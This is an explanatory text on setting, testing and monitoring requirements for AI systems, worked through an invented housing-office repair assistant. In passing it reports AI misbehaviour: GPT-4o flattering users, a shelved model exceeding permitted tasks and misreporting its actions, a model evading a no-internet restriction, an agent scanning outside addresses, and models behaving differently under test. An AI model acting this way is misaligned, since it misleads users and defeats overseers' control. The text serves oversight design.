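The search could find failures only in scenarios that its grammar could express. The experiments varied people, clothes, positions and weather, so they could not have revealed a failure when a dog runs into the road or a pedestrian falls. The published software accepts richer scenarios, but someone still has to think of adding these events. This is a reason to hold the stakeholder review before the tests and pass its concerns to whoever writes the grammar.

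No stakeholders took part in the study. The researchers decided which failures were acceptable and sorted them mostly by hand. They also didn't compare REAL with a team that only tested the car and retrained the model, and they say their results don't isolate the effect of the framework. The experiment therefore shows how the steps fit together, but not that an organisation would build a safer system by following them.

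### What practitioners say they do

There is some evidence that teams already work in a similar way. Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, interviewed 36 practitioners in Europe, Canada and the United States for 60 to 90 minutes each. They built a theory from the transcripts and named it BARD (Behavioral Agent Requirement Discovery). According to the theory, teams discover an agent's requirements by going round a loop of four steps, and have to settle a tension before they can move on from each one:

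| Step | What the team does | Tension to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Clarifies the need and decides which parts call for an agent | Is the prompt a requirement or a piece of implementation? |
| Building | Writes the prompt and chooses the model and tools | How tightly should the team control an agent whose value lies in its flexibility? |
| Evaluating | Judges behaviour with test sets, difficult cases and repeated runs | Does the client or the technical team decide what is good enough? |
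| Discovering | Turns failures into new requirements | Should the original specification stand, or should requirements follow from failures? |

One interviewee called changing the prompt a requirements decision, and another called it a technical tweak. In BARD, teams treat it as a requirements decision that they make during a technical discussion. They accept some variation in the agent's behaviour and set tighter limits where the task is riskier. The client makes the final decision on whether the agent is good enough, and the team rewrites what it has learned as evaluation criteria for the next round.

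Some failures would have been hard to predict. One interviewee described an agent for analysing computer logs that took its role as an "analyst" too literally and began writing scripts to scan outside internet addresses. After reviewing its failures, another team added a requirement that the agent avoid unfounded confidence, and the product manager delayed the release.

But not every project needs the loop. One interviewee's project was small and well defined, and its first simple specification turned out to be almost right. Another interviewee described building a series of prototypes rather than gradually refining one system. The invented office needs the loop for only some of its work. It can specify at the start how fixed code should pick a contractor from the rota, but it will probably learn from failures which messages the model misreads.

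These interviews can't show that discovering requirements in this way produces better agents. Cannavale and colleagues relied on what people told them and did not examine any prompts or test suites. They recruited through their own contacts, referrals and a public LinkedIn post. At least 34 of the 36 interviewees were developers, architects or product managers, so the account of how clients accept an agent comes mainly from the people who build it. Six participants later confirmed that the theory matched their experience, but this doesn't show that it is complete.

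The interviews also can't show whether revised requirements were closer to what the client needed or just easier to meet, because a team that lowered its standard to meet a deadline may sincerely remember having learned what the client needed. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to compare successive versions of the requirements with the test results that came before each change. Cannavale and colleagues expect the theory to fit less well in regulated or safety-critical work, where more has to be settled in advance.

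### Whether repetition leads to the requirement

*Agentic Problem Frames* makes a much stronger claim about loops. It expresses the outcome of an agent's repeated acting and checking as:

lim t→T {Sₜ, Kₜ₊₁} ⊢ R

Sₜ is the specification that the agent works out for step t, and Kₜ₊₁ is what it has verified by the end of that step. The paper presents this formula as proof that an agent will inevitably come to satisfy the requirement if its knowledge is continually corrected.

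The formula states that conclusion without proving it. A claim that something approaches a limit requires a measure of its distance from that limit, and the paper doesn't define one. It also gives no reason why each step must bring the agent closer. Its evidence is two designs on paper, for a business-travel assistant and a manager of industrial equipment, and it ends by asking for partners to test the method.

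A simple invented calculation shows what can go wrong when a supplier keeps revising a system. Let m be the number of emergencies that the assistant misses in a year. Suppose each revision fixes a share f of them but causes b new misses among messages that the assistant used to handle correctly. Then

mₜ₊₁ = (1 − f) mₜ + b

and m approaches b/f. If each revision fixes half the misses and causes ten new ones, an assistant that starts with 40 goes to 30, then 25, then 22.5, and settles at 20. The process does converge, but never gets below the office's limit of 16. The same thing can happen with hidden failures. If the tests can detect only 30 of the 40 misses, the supplier can fix all 30 and report a perfect score while ten tenants a year still wait. Bennaceur and colleagues are more careful, and leave open when a cycle of repairs converges.

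*Agentic Problem Frames* is more useful on who should do the checking. Its principle is that whoever carries out a task shouldn't approve the result. The travel assistant looks for the e-ticket in the traveller's email to confirm that the booking exists, then asks the traveller whether the itinerary is what they wanted. The invented office's rule that a crew member must confirm each urgent booking serves the same purpose.

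Neither check would catch a gas leak that the assistant files as routine, because the booking exists and the tenant may be happy with a quick and friendly reply. A loop that relies on people's approval will make a system better at getting approval, which may not be what its owner wanted.

### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that reached all users by 25 April 2025. The updated model was too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI judged the behaviour unacceptable, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

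The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. The invented office therefore has good reason to test the whole configuration named in its draft, even if the supplier has tested every part.

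Before the release, the model had done well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the measurements over this vague unease and released the model.

The company's published description of how its models should behave explicitly discourages flattery, but its pre-release tests did not check for it, so verification left out an existing requirement. The trial with users, which stood in for validation, couldn't make up for this, because people who enjoy being flattered will tend to rate a flattering model highly.

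Experts' unease about a new version is a good reason to delay its release for long enough to write a test. It should not always overrule test results, because a tester may just dislike a new tone. In the invented office, such a test would take an afternoon. A duty officer who finds the new version "a bit too reassuring" could pick out 20 replies that gave that impression. Colleagues could then compare them with the old version's replies to the same messages, without knowing which version each reply came from, and judge which ones might lead a tenant to stay in a dangerous flat.

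After the failure, OpenAI made its requirements stricter. It promised to add tests for flattery and to block releases over issues such as deception, unreliability or personality, even when it has only indirect measurements or testers' judgments. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. These are promises in the company's own account of its mistake, but they change the requirement in the direction the evidence supports.

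### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) that in internal tests the model sometimes went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user, and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

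The model had improved in other ways, and was less likely to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The two results may be connected, because an agent that keeps trying after the permitted methods fail has more chances to try one that isn't permitted. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making a model more persistent and keeping it from doing unsafe or unauthorised things.

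If OpenAI had averaged all its test results, the gain in persistence could have cancelled out the loss of control. OpenAI evidently treated staying within permission as a requirement that other strengths couldn't offset. The invented office should treat its ban on moving other tenants' bookings the same way, however good the assistant's booking rate is.

The model also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says the original Wall Street Journal report did not name them. "No worse than the version in use" is a useful standard because it exists before anyone sees the new results. But a small test can't detect a small decline, so a series of slightly worse versions could each pass, and the office needs its fixed limit as well.

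Outsiders can't tell how strict OpenAI's decision was. The news reports give no thresholds or rates, and don't show whether the company set its standard before the tests. It had already faced months of scrutiny over agents that broke into other organisations' systems, and might have decided differently without that scrutiny. Jain also said that the standard is particularly high for models that OpenAI releases to users. It is unclear what standard applies inside the company, where an agent can do damage before release. Mint reports that on 20 September a different OpenAI model got round a restriction during training and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet access. The invented office guards against the same danger by using fictitious contractors in its test copy.

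### Who may change what

Suppose that, three weeks before launch, the invented assistant misses four of the 149 emergencies in its acceptance test, which allows no misses. Somebody points out that four in 149 is only 2.7% and suggests raising the limit from 2% to 5% so that the assistant passes. That would allow it to miss up to 40 emergencies a year instead of 16. The test doesn't support even the new limit, because four misses in 149 show only that the true miss rate is below about 6%.

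This can happen without anyone in the meeting being dishonest. The 2% was partly a guess, the supplier has worked hard, and 5% may sound reasonable to people who have just read the result. It helps to ask whether the office would have made the same change if the assistant had passed. If the office has since found that its own duty officers miss 3% of emergencies, it has a reason to reconsider the limit regardless of the assistant's score, but wanting to keep the launch date is a reason only because the assistant failed.

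Since people are bad at judging their own motives, the office should also settle in advance who decides:

| What changes | Who decides | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, model or code | Supplier, after telling the head of repairs | Which failures the change should fix, and that it doesn't bring back old ones |
| A figure in the specification | Head of repairs | That the satisfaction argument still works with the new figure |
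| A domain assumption | Head of repairs, with the people whose work or habits it describes | Evidence from outside the failed test |
| Operating conditions | Head of repairs, after hearing the tenants affected | How many requests the change excludes, and who will handle them |
| A looser requirement or threshold | The elected council | How many more tenants could be left waiting, and a reason that doesn't depend on the failed test |
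| The objective | The elected council | What the city now wants, and why |

The supplier can suggest any of these changes but decides only the first kind. The head of repairs may add or tighten a requirement without going to the council, although the supplier may ask for more money. Tightening requirements is deliberately easier than loosening them, because after a failure there is nearly always pressure to loosen them.

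Narrowing the operating conditions should be questioned as closely as raising the limit. If the assistant does badly with messages of fewer than five words, the office could declare them out of scope, and the miss rate would fall at once. In REAL's terms, the office would have rewritten Φ so that those failures no longer counted. This may still be the right decision if staff read the short messages. If one request in ten is that short, staff will need another 200 hours a year to read them, and the office should find those hours before it changes the condition.

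The office needs fresh test data after any change. If the supplier adds the four missed messages to the prompt as examples, the assistant could then pass the same test, but this would show only that it can handle four messages whose answers it has been given. A new threshold also needs new data, because people who have already seen a result can always choose a threshold that it meets. The four old messages remain useful as a separate check that every later version has to pass.

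A second attempt also gives a bad assistant another chance to pass by luck. If the contract allows two attempts and the office wants to keep the total risk of accepting an assistant that misses 2% of emergencies at about 5%, the risk on each attempt must be no more than about 2.5%. Each test then needs 183 emergencies without a miss instead of 149. The office would have to collect 366 emergencies, about five and a half months' worth, and keep the second set from the supplier until it is needed.

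The record of each change should contain the old and new wording, the failed result, the reason and the name of whoever decided. People who later read that the assistant "meets its requirements" can then see whether the assistant improved or the requirements became easier to meet.

These rules come from reasoning about incentives, because there is little research to draw on. In their survey, Ge and colleagues counted 215 papers on testing agents but only 26 on requirements. They found that researchers had not yet resolved how stakeholders should agree on revised requirements, how to rank conflicting requests, or how to check a revision against behaviour people had already accepted.

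The office can still learn under these rules, although a supplier might object that they are too rigid for a system whose behaviour nobody could predict when the office chose the figures. Many of the practitioners in the BARD study would probably agree that the first specification should carry little weight. The office can add the requirement about cancelled visits the same afternoon, and the supplier can rewrite the prompt every day. Only a decision to accept more harm to tenants has to wait for the council, and a council that meets once a month can usually make that decision before the office has collected its next set of test emergencies.

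The contract should also say what happens if the assistant fails both attempts. The invented office may have to stop, as Amsterdam did after its pilot, but it has already considered a simpler web form and an extra member of staff as alternatives.

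## Checking in operation that the requirements still serve the objectives

Suppose the invented housing office's assistant has passed its acceptance test and been in use for a year. It missed 12 of the 800 emergencies (1.5%), which is within its 2% limit, but in 60 emergencies the tenant waited more than 24 hours for a visit. The assistant's misses account for 12 of these delays. The other 48 would have happened even if it had missed none. In 18 of them the duty officer booked the contractor too late (D2), and in 30, all during two freezing weeks, the contractor took more than 20 hours to arrive after the booking (D3).

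The supplier could truthfully report a good year. A manager who saw only the late visits might replace the assistant, which would be expensive and would help at most 12 tenants. The office therefore has to check separately whether the requirements are met, whether the domain assumptions still hold, and whether meeting the requirements still advances the objective.

### Three checks

| Check | Data | Frequency | Owner | Events that force a re-evaluation |
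|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Stored decisions, contractors' reports, emergencies that staff find among routine requests | Response times daily, miss rate after each confirmed emergency | Head of repairs | The miss-rate test raises an alarm, the assistant crosses a fixed limit, or the supplier replaces the model |
| Domain assumptions | Times of bookings and visits, urgent bookings per day, mix of faults and languages, wording of missed emergencies | D2 and D3 weekly, D1 and D4 monthly | Contracts manager | Urgent bookings stay above four a day for a week, the contractor changes, or the request form changes |
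| Objective | Time from the start of each emergency to the visit, whether the home was then safe, emergencies that nobody reported, damage claims | Every three months | The city's internal auditor, who reports to the council | Somebody is hurt, more than 2% of a quarter's emergencies wait over 24 hours, or the city redefines an emergency |

The frequency of each check depends partly on how quickly evidence arrives. For every booking, the office knows when a contractor reached the door, so it can check D3 each week. But there are only about 15 emergencies a week, so a single miss would raise that week's miss rate from zero to nearly 7%, and a weekly percentage would alarm or reassure people mostly by chance.

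The head of repairs chose the assistant and may have to defend it to the council, so somebody else should judge whether tenants are better off. The contracts manager can check the duty officer's booking times because she doesn't work those shifts.

When staff discover a missed emergency, they have to work out whether S or D1 failed. They can mix the message with 20 ordinary ones and give them all to two duty officers who don't know what the contractor found. If the officers recognise the emergency, S failed and the supplier needs to fix the system. If they don't, as might happen with the tenant who wrote "there is no light" during a power cut, D1 failed and the office should change the form.

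D4, the assumption that live requests resemble those in the test, is easier to check early. The office can track the kinds of fault, languages and message lengths in live requests without knowing which of the assistant's answers were right. This could have revealed the rise in electrical faults after the storms before anyone traced a missed emergency. It wouldn't reveal a change in what counts as the right answer, such as a new rule that a broken boiler is an emergency only in winter. Whoever changes such a rule therefore has to tell the contracts manager.

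In a re-evaluation, the office goes through the satisfaction argument line by line and decides whether to keep the assistant as it is, restrict it, change it or retire it. The office should set a deadline, perhaps ten working days, and decide beforehand who will read the affected requests until the re-evaluation is finished. Otherwise the assistant can keep running unchanged while the office holds meetings about the alarm.

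### Acting on the results

The results for the requirements and the objective can combine in four ways:

| | Objective achieved | Objective missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Requirements met** | Continue, and check whether luck or somebody's unrecorded work explains the result | Look for a false assumption, then for a wrong or missing requirement. Don't change the model yet |
| **Requirements unmet** | Find out what is protecting tenants. Then repair the assistant, make that protection official, or ask the council for a looser requirement | Send the affected requests to staff or restore the previous version at once. Then find out whether the unmet requirement explains the missed objective |

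The office's first year belongs in the top right cell. Most of the late visits came from the duty officer's queue and from the contractor in cold weeks, so retraining the model would be the wrong response. The city should pay for a second crew in January and find out why bookings were late.

Sometimes every assumption holds and the objective is still not met. Suppose the city starts paying the contractor a bonus for reaching emergencies within 24 hours. Crews begin to visit briefly to look at the leak, then return three days later with the part. R holds in every case, but the leak continues until the crew returns. The requirement has to change so that a visit counts only when it makes the home safe.

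The bottom left cell is easy to misread as good news. Suppose the assistant misses 5% of emergencies, or 40 a year, but one night officer distrusts it and rereads everything it marks as routine. She catches the missed emergencies, so every tenant gets a visit in time, but only until she goes on leave. The office could make her rereading part of the service and pay for it, or have the supplier repair the assistant, but it shouldn't loosen the limit just because the tenants seem fine.

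Both results can also look good because little went wrong. A mild winter with 600 emergencies gives little evidence about whether contractors can keep up in a freezing week, so the office should record D3 as untested for such a week.

When both results are bad, the office should protect tenants before it investigates. It shouldn't assume that one failure caused the other. If the assistant missed 24 emergencies and 60 tenants waited too long, repairing the assistant would still leave 36 late visits unexplained.

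To use the table, the office must know whether it achieved the objective. It may not know, because a missed emergency looks like a routine request until somebody notices it. A lack of complaints is therefore not a reason to put the service in the left-hand column.

### Why rereading a sample finds so little

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists missing *ground truth* among the barriers to monitoring. Ground truth means the correct answers against which to judge a system. Duty officers can label every test request before release, but once the assistant is in use, labelling all 40,000 requests would take as long as working without it.

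Rereading a random sample seems a reasonable compromise. Suppose the assistant misses 16 emergencies a year, the most the office was prepared to accept. It also marks 5% of the 39,200 routine requests as emergencies or passes them to staff, and correctly marks the other 37,240 as routine. Including the 16 misses, it marks 37,256 requests as routine, of which about one in 2,300 is an emergency.

If staff reread 500 of them, the number of missed emergencies they can expect to find is

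500 × 16 / 37,256 ≈ 0.2

Staff who audit 500 requests have a 19% chance of finding any of the 16 emergencies the assistant missed. If the assistant gets worse and misses 40 in a later year, the chance is still only 42%, so the audit would probably find nothing in either year. If an audit of 500 finds no misses, staff can be 95% confident only that the assistant missed fewer than about 220 emergencies, and 220 is more than a quarter of all emergencies. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of 16 misses, staff would have to reread about 6,400 requests, which takes 320 hours.

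The office therefore needs evidence from what happens afterwards. A tenant whose emergency has gone into the routine queue will often write or ring again. A contractor who arrives a week later may report that the job should have been urgent. Damage claims and visits by the fire brigade are useful too, although they come late.

Suppose 12 of the 16 tenants whose emergencies were missed contact the office again within two days, and so do 745 (2%) of the 37,240 tenants with routine problems. Staff would take about 38 hours to reread those 757 requests and would find 12 emergencies. That is one emergency in every 63 requests, compared with one in 2,300 in the random sample.

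But this approach misses the four tenants who didn't call back, who may differ from the others because, for example, they speak little English or have given up on the office. Rao and colleagues report a similar worry that people tend to ignore automatic feedback requests unless they are unhappy. A small random audit is still worth its 25 hours, because it includes quiet tenants and reveals common errors such as sending an electrician to a leak. The office could take extra samples from groups that rarely call back, and ring some of those tenants.

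### Detecting a rise in the miss rate

Once the office can find missed emergencies, it can watch for a rise in the miss rate. Suppose it wants to know whether the rate has risen from 2% to 5%, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of overlooking the rise.

A test on a fixed number of emergencies would need about 300 of them, over four months' worth. A *sequential test* usually finishes sooner because the office updates a score after each emergency and stops when the evidence is strong enough. The score starts at zero. Each result changes it by the logarithm of how much more likely that result is at a 5% miss rate than at 2%:

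- a miss adds ln(0.05 / 0.02) = 0.916
- a correctly handled emergency subtracts 0.031, because ln(0.95 / 0.98) = −0.031

A miss moves the score much further because misses are rare, and a rise to 5% would make them two and a half times as common. The two accepted error rates determine where to stop:

- alarm at ln(0.90 / 0.05) = 2.89
- all-clear at ln(0.10 / 0.95) = −2.25

Four misses in a row would raise the alarm at once. After 50 emergencies it takes five misses in total, and after 100 it takes seven. If there are no misses, the office gets the all-clear after 73 emergencies, which takes just under five weeks, and then starts again from zero.

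If the miss rate is 5%, each emergency raises the score by an average of 0.05 × 0.916 − 0.95 × 0.031, or 0.0163. The test ends at the alarm nine times in ten and at the all-clear once in ten, so the average final score is 0.9 × 2.89 − 0.1 × 2.25 = 2.38. Dividing 2.38 by 0.0163 gives an average of about 146 emergencies, which take a little over nine weeks. The real average is somewhat longer, because the last miss usually pushes the score past the alarm line and this calculation ignores the excess.

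Over those nine weeks the assistant misses about seven emergencies instead of three. The delay comes from keeping the false-alarm rate low, so the office should have other ways to react to serious cases. A single missed gas leak should lead to an investigation the same day, regardless of the score.

Each restart of the test also brings another chance of a false alarm. If the miss rate stays at 2%, each round takes about 164 emergencies on average, so in a year the office completes nearly five rounds and has roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one false alarm. A storm can also cause a false alarm, because it produces clusters of similar messages.

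The test's greatest weakness is that it needs emergencies whose status is known. The office learns about most of the emergencies the assistant catches, but not all those it misses. Suppose staff discover only half the misses. At a true miss rate of 5%, they know of 20 misses and 760 catches a year, an apparent rate of 2.6%. The score then tends to fall, and the test will probably give the all-clear. The office has to estimate what share of misses it finds and adjust both rates before it can trust the result.

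It can check the model much faster by sending it old messages whose correct urgency is already known. Replaying 300 confirmed emergencies takes minutes and could reveal a faulty model update the same day. The replay can't detect drift, because the messages are old. Some models can also recognise tests, according to Rao and colleagues, so they may behave differently in real use. The replayed messages should therefore arrive through the same form and at the same hours as real ones, with fixed code to stop any resulting bookings from reaching a crew.

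### How a quick response hides the harm it prevents

Outcome data become harder to interpret when the office acts on the assistant's warnings. Suppose that before the assistant arrived, staff left messages about water near a light fitting until the next day, and 30 in 100 of those leaks caused serious damage. The assistant now sends a crew within hours, and only 3 in 100 cause serious damage. Dripping taps, which wait a week, cause serious damage more often than these leaks, in 4 cases out of 100.

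Leaks near lights look harmless in the new records because somebody came quickly, so anyone who has only those records will conclude that water near a light is less dangerous than a dripping tap. If the supplier trains the next version on those records, that version may learn to file such leaks as routine, and the damage will return.

An intervention can also hide the assistant's mistakes. When the night officer rereads a request the assistant marked as routine, finds that it is an emergency and sends a crew, the tenant gets a visit within 24 hours. The records then show a success even though the assistant missed the emergency. Rao and colleagues report that one participant in NIST's workshops asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and interventions affects the monitoring of drift, but they do not give an answer.

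The invented office can reduce the problem by having the contractor record on arrival what the fault would probably have done within the next 24 hours, using a written definition. A second engineer then judges a sample from photographs. These judgments are uncertain, but they don't depend on whether the crew prevented the damage. The system should also record the assistant's original urgency separately from any correction by staff, so that a fault the assistant underrated still counts as a miss when staff catch it.

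A comparison with tenants who got a slower response would be better evidence, but the office can't delay visits for suspected gas leaks. It could make the comparison for doubtful cases, such as a boiler that cuts out now and then in October, by choosing at random whether a crew comes within six hours or within 24. Both groups would still get a visit in time. But the office would need over 400 cases in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in serious damage from 10% to 5%. That could take years, so it will have to rely mostly on contractors' judgments.

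### What practitioners report

There is no widely accepted monitoring method that the office could copy. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025 with 33 experts from US federal agencies, 26 invited outside experts, and 157 participants from a larger consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers, and sorted the comments and excerpts by the kind of monitoring they concerned and the problems they described.

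Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and how, and some didn't know what the plan was once somebody detected an anomaly. They asked who should do the monitoring, who was responsible for resolving incidents, and how often to re-evaluate a system. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Another question, from one of the papers in the review, was what should trigger a re-evaluation. The invented office's table of three checks includes these details. An office that leaves them blank will probably have to settle them during an emergency.

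Participants also warned about measuring what is easy to measure. They mentioned *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people try to control it, as happened when the invented contractor's crews began making brief visits to earn the bonus. They also mentioned the *streetlight effect*, in which people search where data are available instead of where the problem probably is. The invented office has precise figures for the assistant's response time but almost none for unreported emergencies, so its meetings could easily focus on response time.

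How people interact with a system took up more of the workshop discussion than of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that monitoring these interactions may be relatively underexplored. For the invented office, it would include checking whether duty officers have stopped reading the cases they receive and whether tenants have learned to write "flood".

Monitoring also has drawbacks that may discourage organisations from doing it properly. Participants mentioned the expense of human reviewers, the difficulty of hiring experts, and the risk that logs would expose private information. Some doubted whether an organisation's own compliance monitoring could be trusted, and third-party evaluations are often one-off. This is a reason to have the invented city's auditor report to the council, although the auditor still depends on records kept by the repairs department and the supplier.

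The study is evidence of what concerns people who work on monitoring, but it doesn't measure how many organisations monitor their systems or whether monitoring prevents harm. The workshops weren't recorded, so the quotations come from notes, and the review included papers only up to June 2025. The study concentrates on advanced generative AI, so some of the difficulties may be smaller for an assistant with one task and two permitted actions.

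### What is obligatory

The European Union's AI Act sets special duties for *high-risk* systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use (listed in Annex III), and others because they are part of a product covered by other safety laws (Annex I). Article 9 covers risk management, and Article 72 covers *post-market monitoring*, the checks that a provider makes once a system is in use.

*Article 72* (AI Act Service Desk) requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow them to evaluate whether the system still complies with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and must follow a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation.

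If the invented city were in the EU and its assistant counted as high-risk, Article 72 would apply to the supplier as the provider. But the office holds the contractors' reports and the visit times, so the contract should specify which of these the supplier gets, and how often. Article 72 concerns compliance with the Act's own requirements, so a supplier could comply fully in a year when 48 tenants waited because of late bookings and overworked crews. The office would still have to check its own assumptions and objective.

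*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus, postponed many of the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 9, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I.

The start date for Article 72 is less clear. The article belongs to a chapter that the Omnibus did not postpone, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus* treats the monitoring duty as applicable since then to providers of some systems under Annex I. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the requirements that providers have to monitor against, are postponed, and a provider probably could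 not fully carry out the duty before they apply. The European Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

The main rules apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the relevant starting date, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that launched such a system in November 2027 could therefore have almost three years to comply. The extra time also gives its supplier a reason to avoid significant improvements until 2030, so the city should not postpone its own checks just because the law does not yet require compliance.

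The Omnibus also makes it easier to check for certain biases. Organisations that use AI systems may now process especially sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct those biases and other data, including anonymised data, would not be enough. They must follow safeguards, which include deleting the data afterwards. The rule doesn't require these checks, so an office that never compares its tenants' results by ethnic origin doesn't break it.

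In the United States, White House memorandum M-25-21 sets continuous monitoring requirements for federal agencies, but it wouldn't bind a city housing office. NIST's report binds no one, and it records repeated calls for guidance on monitoring but doesn't provide any.

### Agreeing in advance which changes need a new test

Monitoring is of little use if the supplier must wait months for approval to correct the problems found. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how makers of medical devices that use AI can address this by having future changes reviewed before making them. The plan has three parts: the intended changes; the methods for developing, testing and introducing them; and an assessment of their effects.

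The FDA reviews the plan with the application to market the device. The maker can then introduce the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that some modifications still need a new application. The guidance consists of recommendations, so a maker doesn't need a plan.

The invented office could put a similar plan in its contract:

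| Change | What the supplier has to do first |
|---|---|
| New wording or examples in the prompt | Tell the head of repairs, then replay the latest 300 confirmed emergencies and 2,000 routine requests. No new misses involving gas or carbon monoxide, and no overall increase in misses or false alarms |
| New version of the same model | Give 90 days' notice and pass the same replay. The new version then handles 5% of requests for four weeks while staff also read them |
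| A different model, another language or a new permission | Give 90 days' notice and pass a full acceptance test with new emergencies |

For each planned change, the supplier also writes down who could be harmed if it goes wrong, how the office would notice, and how to reverse it. A change that made the assistant worse at recognising gas leaks could leave a family in danger long before the sequential test raised an alarm, so gas and carbon monoxide have their own rule.

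The 300 messages in the replay don't include emergencies that the current version missed and the office never found. So it is better at detecting emergencies that a new version has started to miss than ones it has started to catch. The office should also keep adding new messages and withhold some from the supplier, which could otherwise adjust the prompt to fit them.

Six changes that each raise the miss rate by 0.3 percentage points could all pass the replay and together raise the rate from 1% to 2.8%. The plan should require a full acceptance test once a year, even if every change was on the list and passed its replay. The office can start setting emergencies aside for the test in the autumn, so that it includes the first cold weeks.
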